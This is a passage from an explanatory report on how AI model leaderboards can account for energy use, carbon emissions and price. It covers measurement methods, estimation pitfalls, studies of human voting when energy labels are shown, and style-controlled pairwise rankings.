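The foundation also runs competitions in which every entrant works under the same computing limit. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the contest on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Entrants build systems specially for these puzzles, so their scores show what a skilled team can do with a small budget, not how an off-the-shelf language model would perform under the same limit.

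The Holistic Agent Leaderboard adds another variable, the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Each entry is a model in a particular scaffold, sometimes at a stated effort level. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against both dollars and tokens and mark the Pareto frontier for each benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. These 2025 results use prices from 24 September of that year, but the leaderboard's software lets users enter newer ones. This is sensible because a price cut changes a model's place on the cost plot even if the model stays the same.

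These leaderboards either publish both ability and cost or hold the budget fixed, and none subtracts a cost effect from the ability score. Their figures are in dollars and tokens, so a reader who cares about electricity still needs a separate measurement.

### When adjustment is justified

Some things that use energy or time affect scores without being part of ability. For example, delays on the provider's servers may make a model fail a test that has a deadline, and may irritate people who are voting on the quality of its replies.

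CoworkerBench uses a simulated clock that advances 30 seconds each time an agent takes a turn, however long the computer really takes, so a model on slow servers has as many turns before a deadline as one on fast servers. Barres and colleagues still needed real time limits to end stalled runs. When some runs of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached the original one-hour limit without passing, the researchers repeated those tasks with a two-hour limit. Without the repeats, the scores would have depended partly on how fast the models were served.

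The provider can also change the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights (its parameters) without telling customers. Services that pass requests to several providers could also supply differently quantized versions under one name. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, which saves memory and can reduce both energy use and accuracy. An evaluator who unknowingly tests two versions might attribute a difference in results to energy when the model had changed. Recording the exact version and keeping it fixed throughout the test avoids this mistake.

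The test software can change both a model's score and its cost. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on ARC-AGI-3 for $40,705 with the standard software, but 99.9% for $18,817 with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize publishes results for both set-ups. Comparing two models' scores from different set-ups would mix the effect of the software with differences between the models.

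Padding is the strongest case for a statistical adjustment. A model that repeats the question, adds a needless summary or makes the same point twice uses more electricity, and it may win votes from people who mistake length for quality. If the ranking is meant to measure the quality of the content, padding is a confounder, and analysts can adjust for the length of the visible answer, as LMArena does in its style-controlled rankings.

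Even if analysts adjust the ranking, they should adjust for padding, such as repetition, and not for total energy. Suppose two models each use 8 Wh per response, but one uses most of it to check a calculation and the other to repeat itself. Adjusting for energy would treat them identically. An energy meter records only the total, so analysts also need to know what the tokens were used for.

Padding can be hard to identify. Checking answers may catch mistakes on some questions, even though it seems to waste energy when the model already has the right answer. To find out whether text is padding, an evaluator can run the model again with that text switched off or cut short, using enough questions to detect a small change in accuracy. If the model answers as many questions correctly as before, the extra text was padding for that test. If accuracy falls, the text helped the model answer correctly,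 and the ranking should leave its contribution in the ability score.

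## Measuring energy, carbon and price for each model

A ranking that uses energy needs an energy figure for every model, but developers rarely supply one. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one model uses compared with another. Most figures therefore come from outsiders, who decide which equipment to count and which requests to test, and often guess at what they cannot measure. These decisions can change a model's figure by more than the difference between two models.

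### From tokens to grams

Suppose a server draws 5 kW while it generates 2,500 tokens a second across all its users. A watt is one joule (J) per second, so the server uses 5,000 J each second, or 2 J per token. A watt-hour is 3,600 J.

The invented model D generates 600 tokens in an average answer. This takes 1,200 J, or 0.33 Wh, which data-centre overhead (a PUE of 1.2) raises to 0.4 Wh. Model A runs on the same kind of server but generates 12,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. Its answer takes 24,000 J, or 6.67 Wh, which rises to 8 Wh with overhead. Both models use the same energy per token, so A uses twenty times as much per answer only because it generates twenty times as many tokens.

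It is easy to use one user's speed in this calculation instead of the server's total speed. If 50 people share the server equally, each of them sees 50 tokens a second, and dividing 5,000 watts by that speed gives 100 J per token, which is 50 times too high. It is just as easy to use the wrong power. A University of Michigan team that measures the energy use of AI models warns that many estimates multiply the maximum power of a GPU by the number of GPUs, which gives only an upper limit (University of Michigan, 2026). If the manufacturer rated the server above at 10 kW, using that rating would double the estimate.

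The calculation also ignores the energy needed to read the prompt, which is small for a short question but large for a programming agent that reads whole files. Boettiger, who runs a dashboard of AI emissions, notes that programming prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, and that dividing the emissions by output tokens alone would overstate emissions per token by 10 to 20 times. Anyone reporting a figure per token should therefore say which tokens it counts.

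Generating the 0.4 Wh that model D uses emits 0.16 grams of CO2 on a grid with a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh, and 0.02 grams on a grid with 50. Generating model A's 8 Wh on the cleaner grid emits 0.4 grams, while generating model B's 2 Wh on the dirtier one emits 0.8 grams. A ranking by carbon could therefore put A ahead of B because of where their developers rent servers, even though A uses four times as much electricity.

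Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) reports that a typical request to Kimi K3, a large open model, emits about 0.4 grams in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas on identical hardware. Berget AI sells computing in Sweden, so it has an interest in publicising this comparison, but differences of that size between grids are normal.

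Companies can also choose between two carbon intensities for the same site. A location-based figure describes the local grid, while a market-based figure credits the company for the clean power it buys. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* gives 345 grams per kWh by location for 2024 and 94 by market. Google uses the market-based figure, which puts emissions from the electricity for its median Gemini prompt (0.24 Wh) at 0.023 grams instead of 0.083. Berget AI reports location-based emissions, so a table using both companies' published numbers would favour Google by a factor of 3.7 because of the accounting method alone.

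### Which equipment to count

Google's study also shows how much the result depends on which energy use is counted. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips use 0.14. The ordinary processors and memory in the same machines use 0.06, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand use 0.02, and cooling and other overhead use 0.02. Google then repeated the calculation the way many outside studies do, counting only the chips and only the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This gave 0.10 Wh, so the full figure was 2.4 times as high for the same product in the same month.

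Outsiders who can measure only the chips usually scale up that reading to estimate the total. Epoch AI, a research group, multiplies the power of the chips by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and then by PUE, for which it cites US averages of 1.14 in specialised AI data centres and 1.43 in all data centres. A chip reading of 1 Wh therefore becomes 2.1 or 2.6 Wh, compared with 1.7 Wh using the proportions in Google's breakdown. Garland and Heneghan apply a further factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, networking and spare machines, but parts of that factor are illustrative assumptions.

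Multiplying every model's figure by the same number does not change the models' ranking, but mixing figures from different sources can. If one developer's figure covers only the chips and another's covers everything, the first developer's model may look more efficient when it isn't.

Making the hardware also causes emissions. Google adds about 0.01 grams per prompt for this, nearly a third of its market-based total. Nvidia does not publish figures for its chips, so *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses an older estimate of 3,700 kg for a server with eight GPUs. Spread over a four-year working life, this comes to 13 grams per hour for each GPU.

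### How busy the server is

GPUs use much less energy per request when they process many requests together, a practice called batching. Morrison and colleagues sent the same 2,400 chat prompts to several small open models, each running on one Nvidia H100 GPU. OLMo 2 7B used 18 Wh for the whole set when the prompts arrived all at once, but 358 Wh, about 20 times as much, when they arrived at roughly one per second.

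The load can change which model uses less energy. When all the prompts were sent at once, OLMo 1B used 4 Wh and OLMoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, used 6 Wh. At one prompt a second, OLMo 1B used 165 Wh and OLMoE used 151 Wh. A leaderboard should therefore test every model at the same load, preferably one close to what its readers will use, and report that load.

### Which requests to count

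Most chat requests are short, but a few use a lot of energy. In Garland and Heneghan's model of university AI use, the top 10% of requests account for about 60% of the electricity. They calculate that multiplying a "typical" energy figure by the number of prompts people type would underestimate the total by a factor of about 3.4. Part of the error comes from the long requests, and the rest comes from typed prompts that each trigger several calls to a model.

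Median energy per answer is a poor basis for comparing models, and anyone who pays for the electricity needs the mean. Suppose one model uses 0.2 Wh for each of nine answers and 5 Wh for a tenth, while another always uses 0.4 Wh. The first has the lower median, 0.2 Wh, but its mean is 0.68 Wh and it uses 70% more electricity over the ten answers.

Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. Several models serve the Gemini app. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. The figure does not describe a single Gemini model that a leaderboard could list, and it goes out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

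Longer tasks use much more energy. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query to a large model and 3.91 Wh for queries 15 times as long. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* analyses one user's logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimates that the median session uses around 600 Wh. The figure could be from 250 to 1,200 Wh, depending on how much energy the agent needs to reuse text it has already processed.

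### Measuring open models

Anyone can download an open model and measure the energy it uses. *AI Energy Score*, a public leaderboard hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, does this on H100 GPUs. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) covers 166 models and ten tasks, including summarising text and generating images. For each task, a model processes 1,000 items drawn from three datasets. The rating counts only the energy used by the GPUs. The project processes one item at a time, so its figures are likely to be higher than those of a busy commercial service.

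Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* rates models from one to five stars for energy efficiency. It compares text-generation models only with others in the same one of three size classes: those that fit on a consumer GPU, those that need one H100 and those that need several. A five-star model in the largest class could therefore use more energy than a one-star model in the smallest. Each update recalculates the stars, so a model can lose a star because its competitors improved.

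Hugging Face describes the star system in two ways that can give different results. It says that the range of energy use is divided into five equal bands, but also that each star rating covers 20% of the models. If five models used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 Wh, equal bands would give four of them five stars, while equal shares would give each model a different rating, so the watt-hours are a safer basis for a ranking than the stars.

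### Inferring energy from speed

Outsiders cannot attach a meter to a closed model, but they can time it. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 open and closed models from the speed of their APIs. In simplified form, their calculation is:

energy = (waiting time + output tokens / tokens per second) × power assigned to the request × PUE

Jegham and colleagues take response times from public speed tests but mostly infer the power. They assume that the largest models run on servers with eight GPUs and that eight requests share each server. At the same speed, the energy estimate per request would halve if 16 requests shared the server and double if four did.

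OpenAI's GPT-4o uses an estimated 0.42 Wh for a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,500-token answer, the estimates range from 0.34 Wh for Meta's smallest Llama model to 39 Wh for OpenAI's o3, which generates reasoning text before its answer.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B show the weakness of the method. They are the same size, and Jegham and colleagues assign them the same hardware, but estimate that a short prompt uses 1.10 Wh with the first and 0.25 Wh with the second. The difference comes almost entirely from how fast the APIs responded, and much of it may be due to the provider rather than the model, as with davinci in HELM's timing tests.

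The estimate can even fall when actual energy use rises. A provider can speed up its answers by putting fewer requests on each GPU. Morrison and colleagues' measurements suggest that this raises the energy per request, but the formula would give a lower estimate because the answer took less time. Jegham and colleagues also use their estimates to rank the models by efficiency, so any such errors carry over into that ranking.

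### Matching closed models to open ones

CLEER, which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, measures the energy use of open models and estimates that of closed ones. Boris Gamazaychikov, who runs the group, also helped create AI Energy Score. The researchers measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on various hardware and at various loads. They made over 2,400 test runs, covering more than 425 million tokens. They then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar performance, and used the measured power of those open models to estimate the closed model's energy use.

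This method has a firmer basis than assuming the same server and load for all models. But it assumes that a closed model is as efficient as its open counterparts, so it could miss a design that saves electricity without changing the performance outsiders observe. Google's models need a separate method because they run on Google's own chips, which outsiders cannot meter. The group bases those estimates on Google's published figure, so any difference between the estimates for Gemini and Claude partly reflects the different methods.

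The group found that some models can use more than 30 times as much energy as others for the same task. More capable tiers, such as Claude Opus, used nearly four times as much on average as lighter ones, such as Claude Haiku. An agentic session used 27 times as much as a chat session with the same model. Newer models were not noticeably more efficient than older ones.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so its results reflect energy per token but not verbosity. Models A and D would tie because both use 2 J per token. Claude Opus 5.5 would also get the same result at low and max effort, although it reasons at far greater length at max. The group notes that actual energy use depends on how many tokens a model writes. An evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the energy per token by the number of tokens counted in their own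 tests.

The dashboard's wide boundary includes idle machines, cooling, and the emissions from making hardware and building data centres. Its default carbon intensity is for a data centre with its own gas generators. At 640 grams per kWh, it is almost seven times Google's market-based figure. Users should change this setting before comparing CLEER's emissions estimates with others.

### Energy on the tasks that produced the score

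Accuracy and energy should ideally come from the same test. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) come close in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*. Their company, Vals AI, runs an index of 2,157 agentic tasks in fields such as law, finance and coding. They counted the tokens that 16 open models generated and used EcoLogits to estimate the energy, a program that makes assumptions about the hardware based on a model's size.

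Kimi K3 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and would use about 1,700 kWh for the full index, or 0.79 kWh per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 4 points lower and would use 140 kWh, a twelfth as much. These estimates are based on how many tokens each model wrote, so they account for verbosity, which CLEER leaves out. But they exclude the energy for reading prompts, which can be considerable when an agent works through long documents. They also exclude closed models, because EcoLogits requires a model's size as an input.

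*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compares endpoints, each of which is a particular version of a model served by a particular provider. Its 78 endpoints include 19 for the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Across those 19, accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and estimated energy ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 joules per token.

Much of the difference in accuracy came from quantization. The six quantized endpoints scored an average of 9 points lower on AIME than the other 13. If a leaderboard combined the accuracy of a full-precision endpoint with the energy use of a quantized one, the result would not match any endpoint that users can buy.

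The energy figures in Token Arena are much less reliable than the accuracy figures. Gao and colleagues calculate energy per token by dividing an assumed power draw by the measured speed. For the provider Cerebras, this gives 6.5 J per token, which they reduce to 0.18 J because many requests share the chip, although they do not know how many. Their worked example then gives 670 J per correct answer, while their results table gives 6.2 J for the same endpoint. They attribute the difference to a further adjustment for batching but do not show the calculation. The comparison supports testing endpoints separately, but its energy figures should not be used in a ranking.

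### How far the estimates disagree

Some models appear in several studies. The programmer Willison quotes figures that reporters obtained for two Llama models, and Google's study lists earlier estimates by other researchers.

| Model | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 Wh (reporters) | 0.10 Wh (Jegham and colleagues) | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 Wh (one measuring project) | 1.7 Wh (another measuring project) | 6 |
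| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.9 Wh (reporters) | 2.0 Wh (Jegham and colleagues) | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh (Epoch AI) | 0.42 Wh (Jegham and colleagues) | 1.4 |

These studies did not all use the same prompts, so some disagreement is expected. The close match for the 405-billion-parameter model may be partly luck, since the same two sources differ by a factor of 3.3 on the smallest model. The largest model uses 59 times as much energy as the smallest according to the reporters, but 19 times as much according to Jegham and colleagues.

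The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B varies by more than the average difference between CLEER's capable and lightweight tiers. A ranking should therefore take all its energy figures from one study wherever possible. It should also treat two models as tied if their order depends on an assumption that nobody can check, such as the number of requests sharing a server.

### Price as a substitute

Prices are public and exact, but they are only a rough substitute for energy use. When the Sustainable AI Group compared models in pairs, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one pair in five. Price is therefore a better guide than chance, but it would misplace many models in a long list.

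Electricity is a small part of what customers pay. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for D's answer costs 0.004 cents. If D's developer charged $10 per million output tokens, the customer would pay 0.6 cents for the same answer, or 150 times as much. The rest goes toward things like chips, staff and profit, and it can change even if energy use doesn't. Fowler and colleagues point out that some providers sell tokens at steep discounts to win customers. In Token Arena, the price of gpt-oss-120B ranged from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens across providers.

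In the Vals data, Kimi K3 costs nearly 15 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro per output token, and about 6 times as much per task. Fowler and colleagues describe the two models' environmental footprints as roughly the same, but in their table Kimi K3 uses 2 to 3.7 times as much energy, depending on the version of V4 Pro. Either way, the prices exaggerate the difference in energy use.

Price still belongs in a ranking for readers who care about their bill. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, so the average price per token depends on the mix. Suppose one provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, and another charges $2 and $4. For chats with three input tokens to every output token, the second provider is cheaper, averaging $2.50 per million tokens against $3.00. For searches through long documents, with 20 input tokens to every output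 token, the first is cheaper, averaging $1.38 against $2.10. Dividing the bill for a whole test by the number of tasks avoids choosing a mix and includes the extra tokens a verbose model produces.

### Spreading training over many uses

The per-response figures above exclude training. HELM's formula estimates the emissions of a training run, but developers also run many experiments before the final one. Morrison and colleagues, who worked on the OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, counted these too. The final training runs accounted for 312 of the whole family's 493 tonnes of emissions. Another 159 tonnes came from 813 development runs and 22 from making the hardware, so counting only the final runs would have missed more than a third of the total.

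The site also affects emissions from training. Training one version of OLMo 7B used 149 MWh on a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and Morrison and colleagues count its emissions as zero. Training a matching version at another site used less electricity, 114 MWh, but emitted 70 tonnes.

To add training to the footprint of a response, an analyst has to divide it by the number of responses the model will ever produce:

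training emissions per response = total training emissions / lifetime number of responses

The final training run of OLMo 2 7B emitted 52 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Spread over 100 million responses, that is 0.52 grams each, about ten times what the model emits to generate a response when it answers one prompt a second. Spread over 10 billion responses, it is 0.005 grams each, about a tenth of what generating a response emits. Nobody knows how many responses a model will generate in its lifetime until the developer retires it, and dividing training emissions this way would make a popular model look cleaner than an identical one that few people used.

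A model can also emit more than another in training but less in use. Developers often train small models for much longer than they need to, which makes them better without making them more expensive to run. Llama 3.1 8B emitted about 420 tonnes in training, compared with 62 for the older Llama 2 13B, but on a fully loaded GPU it emits about a third as much per response as Llama 2. By these figures, each model would have to answer about 113 billion prompts before Llama 3.1's total emissions fell below Llama 2's. The comparison is rough because Meta did not say which carbon intensity it used for Llama 2.

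A ranking should list training emissions in a separate column and let readers choose how many uses to divide them by. Someone choosing between two finished models may reasonably ignore that column because the training has already happened, but a government or funder deciding whether to pay for the next model should consider it.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. Morrison and colleagues note that the environmental reporting standards the Act encourages are voluntary.

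In the United States, Senator Markey and Representative Beyer introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 in March. Fowler and colleagues write that it would require data centres to report their energy use and environmental impact. A 2024 version of the bill would only have started work on voluntary standards. California already requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions.

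Energy totals for a company or data centre do not show how much each model uses, because one data centre may serve dozens of models. Large customers may get better figures by asking for them. Hugging Face offers sample contract wording that would require a supplier to provide an AI Energy Score for each model or, failing that, an estimate of the electricity the model uses for typical work.

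## Collecting human votes when energy is shown

An evaluator with an energy figure for every model can print it beside the ranking or show it to voters. If voters see the figure, their votes determine how much energy use affects the ranking, so the evaluator does not have to choose a weight for it. But what the votes measure depends on when voters see the figure.

Suppose model A wins 57% of its contests against model B when voters know nothing about energy use. The site then prints "8 Wh" above A's answer and "2 Wh" above B's, and A's share falls to 40%. Some voters may have thought A's answer was better but not worth another 6 Wh. Others may have judged the answer more harshly because of the label, or voted on the label without reading much. The 40% combines all of these effects, so nobody can work back from it to the original 57%.

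### Labels that voters see first

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested how seeing an energy label before using a model affects which one people choose. They asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. About half the participants also saw an energy label like the EU's for household appliances, which gave the five-star chatbot an F and the three-star chatbot a B. The three-star chatbot was the choice of 4.7% of participants who didn't see the label and 39.3% of those who did.

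Both chatbots were actually GPT-4o mini. Even so, among the people who saw the energy label, those who picked the three-star chatbot were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Their evidence is incomplete because participants chose their own chatbot, and people who pick the greener option may be harder to please. The stars may also have lowered expectations more than the energy label did. Still, a voting site can easily avoid the risk by hiding all labels until people have judged the answers.

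University of Michigan's *Power-hungry AI* describes the ML.ENERGY Colosseum, an early site that showed voters energy use. Visitors voted between two anonymous answers, learned which model had used more energy, and could then revise their choice. ML.ENERGY asked them to judge whether the performance of the model that used more energy "justified the energy consumption", and hid the models' names until both votes were in. The site ran the models on its own GPUs and measured their energy use directly. By 2025 it was no longer running, and the team had not published an analysis of how the energy information changed people's votes.

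### The Generative Energy Arena

Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, supplied such an analysis. Their site pairs a larger and a smaller model from the same family:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku
- Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B

Energy figures for closed models are scarce, so the researchers relied on the larger model in each family using more.

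Visitors first vote blind. If they choose the larger model, the site asks whether they would change their vote "knowing that the other response consumes less energy" and "assuming a loss in quality". Across 694 questions, between 41% and 52% of these voters switched, depending on the model family, averaging about 46%. In the blind votes, the larger and smaller models had been within 2 percentage points of each other. With the switches counted, the smaller models won more than 75% of the time.

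Arriaga and colleagues conclude that for most everyday questions, the extra quality of the larger models does not justify their energy use. Their best evidence is the blind vote, in which people split almost evenly between the larger and smaller models before they learned about energy use. In the two GPT families, voters already preferred the smaller model.

The informed votes are weaker evidence. Among people who preferred the larger model's answer, 54% kept their vote after learning that the model used more energy. These voters thought the difference in quality was worth the extra energy.

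The 75% figure also depends on how the researchers counted ties. Suppose that out of 100 blind votes, 45 go to the larger model, 45 go to the smaller one and 10 are ties. If 46% of the larger model's voters switch, it loses 21 votes and keeps 24. Arriaga and colleagues then give the smaller model its own 45 votes, the 21 switches and all 10 ties, for a total of 76. Nobody asked the people who had voted for a tie about energy. It is reasonable to assume that they would choose whichever of two equally good answers used less energy, but without that assumption the smaller model has 66 votes.

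The site also never asked people who had chosen the smaller model to reconsider, so votes could move in only one direction. It counted every switch as an effect of energy, but some people switch whenever someone asks if they are sure. To measure this, an evaluator could ask a random group of voters to reconsider without telling them anything about energy. If 10% of that group switched, energy would explain only about 36 of the 46 points.

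The wording of the question may also have affected the votes. It gives voters a reason to switch, but they also have to assume that the other answer is worse, which they might not believe. The Colosseum's question, whether the performance justified the energy, is more neutral.

### Who voted, and on what

At least 83% of the questions came from students on an online course run by the Technical University of Madrid, where the researchers work. Each student had to try five set questions and five of their own, so one student with strong views could affect up to ten votes. The site recorded 295 uses of the set questions, which would mean about 59 students if all of them finished the assignment. Students might also guess what their teachers hoped to find.

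The spread between families, from 41% to 52%, could be due to chance because there were so few votes. If the larger models won about 45% of the blind votes, each family had fewer than 80 voters who could switch. The margin of error for a group of that size is around 11 percentage points either way.

The set questions were also easy. They asked for an advertising slogan, a four-line acrostic poem, a recipe from given ingredients, some facts about a town, and an explanation of a technical setting in language models. A small model can do most of these well. The results are weak evidence about tasks such as fixing a large program, where a larger model is more likely to be worth the electricity it uses. Arriaga and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they used only one language (Spanish) and that they did not analyse each type of question separately.

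### Amounts or only "more" and "less"

Voters in the Generative Energy Arena learned which model used more energy, but not how much more. With the invented models, choosing the lower-energy model saves 6 Wh when comparing A with B and 0.5 Wh when comparing C with B, but voters would see the same message for both pairs. These votes therefore cannot show how much quality people would give up to save each watt-hour.

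The message can even be wrong, because it is based on model size, and a small model could use more energy than a large one if its answer is much longer.

Showing bare amounts of energy might not help voters much either. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people, most of whom worked or studied in universities or wrote software. Nearly 95% said they were at least somewhat aware of AI's energy use, but 88.3% misjudged how much a chatbot uses. Their estimates of how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as one full iPhone charge varied widely. Only 39.0% said they would accept worse performance to save energy.

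The researchers then built a chatbot that translated its energy estimates into familiar units, such as phone charges. A voting site could do the same. The 6 Wh difference between A and B would run a 10-watt light bulb for 36 minutes, and the 0.5 Wh difference between C and B would run it for three. Some voters who would switch if told "less energy" might not switch if told the difference was three minutes of light.

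Eleven people used this chatbot for five days and chose its energy-efficient mode for 155 of their 278 prompts. They used the most powerful mode for less than a quarter of prompts, but it accounted for about 89% of the estimated energy. The participants were the researchers' contacts, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. But any count of switched votes would also fail to reflect energy use, because it gives a one-line question as much weight as a request that uses a hundred times the electricity.

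### compar:IA

The French government runs a much larger voting site, compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe it in *compar:IA*. As on Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompt, but they can also react to individual messages. The site shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each one used only afterwards. Visitors don't vote again after seeing this information, so the ranking comes from votes cast without it.

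Counts of compar:IA votes vary by source and by what they include. Termignon and colleagues reported more than 250,000 votes and reactions in February 2026, while the counter on the compar:IA home page showed 226,277 votes in June. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed 149,000 votes on whole conversations and 92,800 reactions that month. The ministry also describes a combined dataset with about 208,000 preferences and more than 115 models. It covers only conversations in French, and the team removes any that seem to contain personal data.

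compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* gives each model a satisfaction score, which statisticians calculate with the Bradley–Terry formula, and lists estimated energy per 1,000 tokens in a separate column. The estimates come from EcoLogits, which needs a model's size, so the ranking shows no energy figure for closed models. After a vote, however, visitors do see estimates for closed models, based on guesses about their size.

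On 16 June 2026 the ranking had 112 models, 76 of them with energy estimates. Models that use more energy appear to be more popular. The 35 models that use less than 0.2 Wh per 1,000 tokens have a median score of 960, and the 25 that use more than 1.5 Wh have a median of 1058. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, a model with a 98-point lead would win about 64% of contests.

Much of this gap is due to age, since many of the least popular small models date from 2024. Among the 19 open models released in 2026, the eight that use less than 0.4 Wh average 1054, and the eleven that use more than 0.7 Wh average 1039. Comparing models that one developer released in the same month also shows how little satisfaction the extra energy can buy:

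| Developer and release date | Parameters (billions) | Estimated Wh per 1,000 tokens | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 2024 | 8 | 0.09 | 872 |
| Meta, July 2024 | 70 | 0.66 | 929 |
| Meta, July 2024 | 405 | 9.13 | 915 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | 284 | 1.52 | 1058 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | 1,600 | 8.89 | 1058 |

The highest-scoring open model, from Mistral AI, has 1137 points and uses an estimated 4.1 Wh. A model with 26 billion parameters has 1114 points and uses 0.08 Wh, about a fiftieth as much. The uncertainty ranges for their ranks overlap, so the votes do not clearly show which model is better.

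These results support Arriaga and colleagues' view that small models satisfy people on many ordinary requests, and they come from far more votes. But compar:IA's users are also volunteers, and many come through schools and universities. Termignon and colleagues warn that people avoid submitting confidential work because the site may publish their prompts. They also note that voters may favour longer or more confident answers and faster models. A blind vote therefore measures perceived quality, which can differ from accuracy, and analysts may still need to adjust for things like answer length.

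### Problems with compar:IA's energy column

The energy estimates are less reliable than the scores. All six models with 70 billion parameters and a standard design have the same figure, 0.66 Wh, so readers cannot use the column to compare their efficiency. The site's explanation of its graph also describes Llama 3 405B as using 10 times as much energy as GLM 4.5, but the figures in its table, 9.13 and 1.89 Wh, differ by a factor of 4.8.

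PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, helped develop the ranking and has also measured the energy use of open models. Its *Etude IA & Environnement* reports tests on six benchmarks, with models of 3 billion to 123 billion parameters run on Nvidia H100 GPUs. PEReN found that a model's number of parameters is not equivalent to its energy use, so energy estimates based on size may be wrong. It also found that better models did not necessarily use more energy, which agrees with the pattern among compar:IA's recent models.

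Like CLEER's estimates, energy per 1,000 tokens doesn't account for the length of answers. A wordy model can therefore gain points from voters who like long answers without any increase in its listed energy use. The French Ministry of Culture's data include token counts and estimated energy for the conversations, so an analyst could calculate energy per answer instead.

### Recording both votes

The safest procedure is to record a blind vote, reveal the energy each answer used, and then let every voter choose again, including those who picked the more efficient model or voted for a tie. The site should keep both votes and hide the models' names until after the second, because people might otherwise switch out of loyalty to a company. compar:IA reveals names and energy together, so to add a second vote it would have to show the energy first.

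Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 contests and A wins 570 of the blind votes. The site then shows that A used 8 Wh and B used 2 Wh. Of A's voters, 240 switch to B, and 20 of B's voters switch to A, leaving A with 350 votes.

A led by 0.28 logits in the blind votes (the natural logarithm of 570/430) and trailed by 0.62 in the informed votes. Showing the energy figures therefore moved the result by 0.90 logits for a difference of 6 Wh, which gives an estimated exchange rate between ability and energy of 0.15 logits per watt-hour for these voters. The rate may not hold for other pairs, since people might ignore a difference of 0.5 Wh, so an evaluator should include pairs with small and large energy gaps.

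The ability ranking should use only the blind votes. They remain valid if a provider moves a model to more efficient hardware, whereas the informed votes reflect energy figures that may soon be out of date. Blind votes are also useful to readers who care more or less about energy than the voters did. A site that collects only informed votes would have to collect new ones for each of these groups.

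## Adjusting rankings built from pairwise votes

Voters who don't know how much energy an answer used can still see its length and formatting. If they prefer longer answers, their votes will favour wordy models, which also tend to use more electricity. Several leaderboards correct for this by adding the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. The same method fails for a model's average energy use, as a few lines of algebra show.

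### How style control works

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in 2024. It wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which works as follows:

1. For every contest, count the tokens, headings, lists and bold passages in both answers.
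2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (first − second) / (first + second). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.
3. Rescale the differences so that the effects of length and formatting are comparable.
4. Add each difference, z, to the Bradley–Terry formula with its own coefficient, γ (gamma), and estimate the abilities and coefficients together from the votes.
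5. Rank the models by their abilities alone.

With a single style feature, the formula is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γz)))

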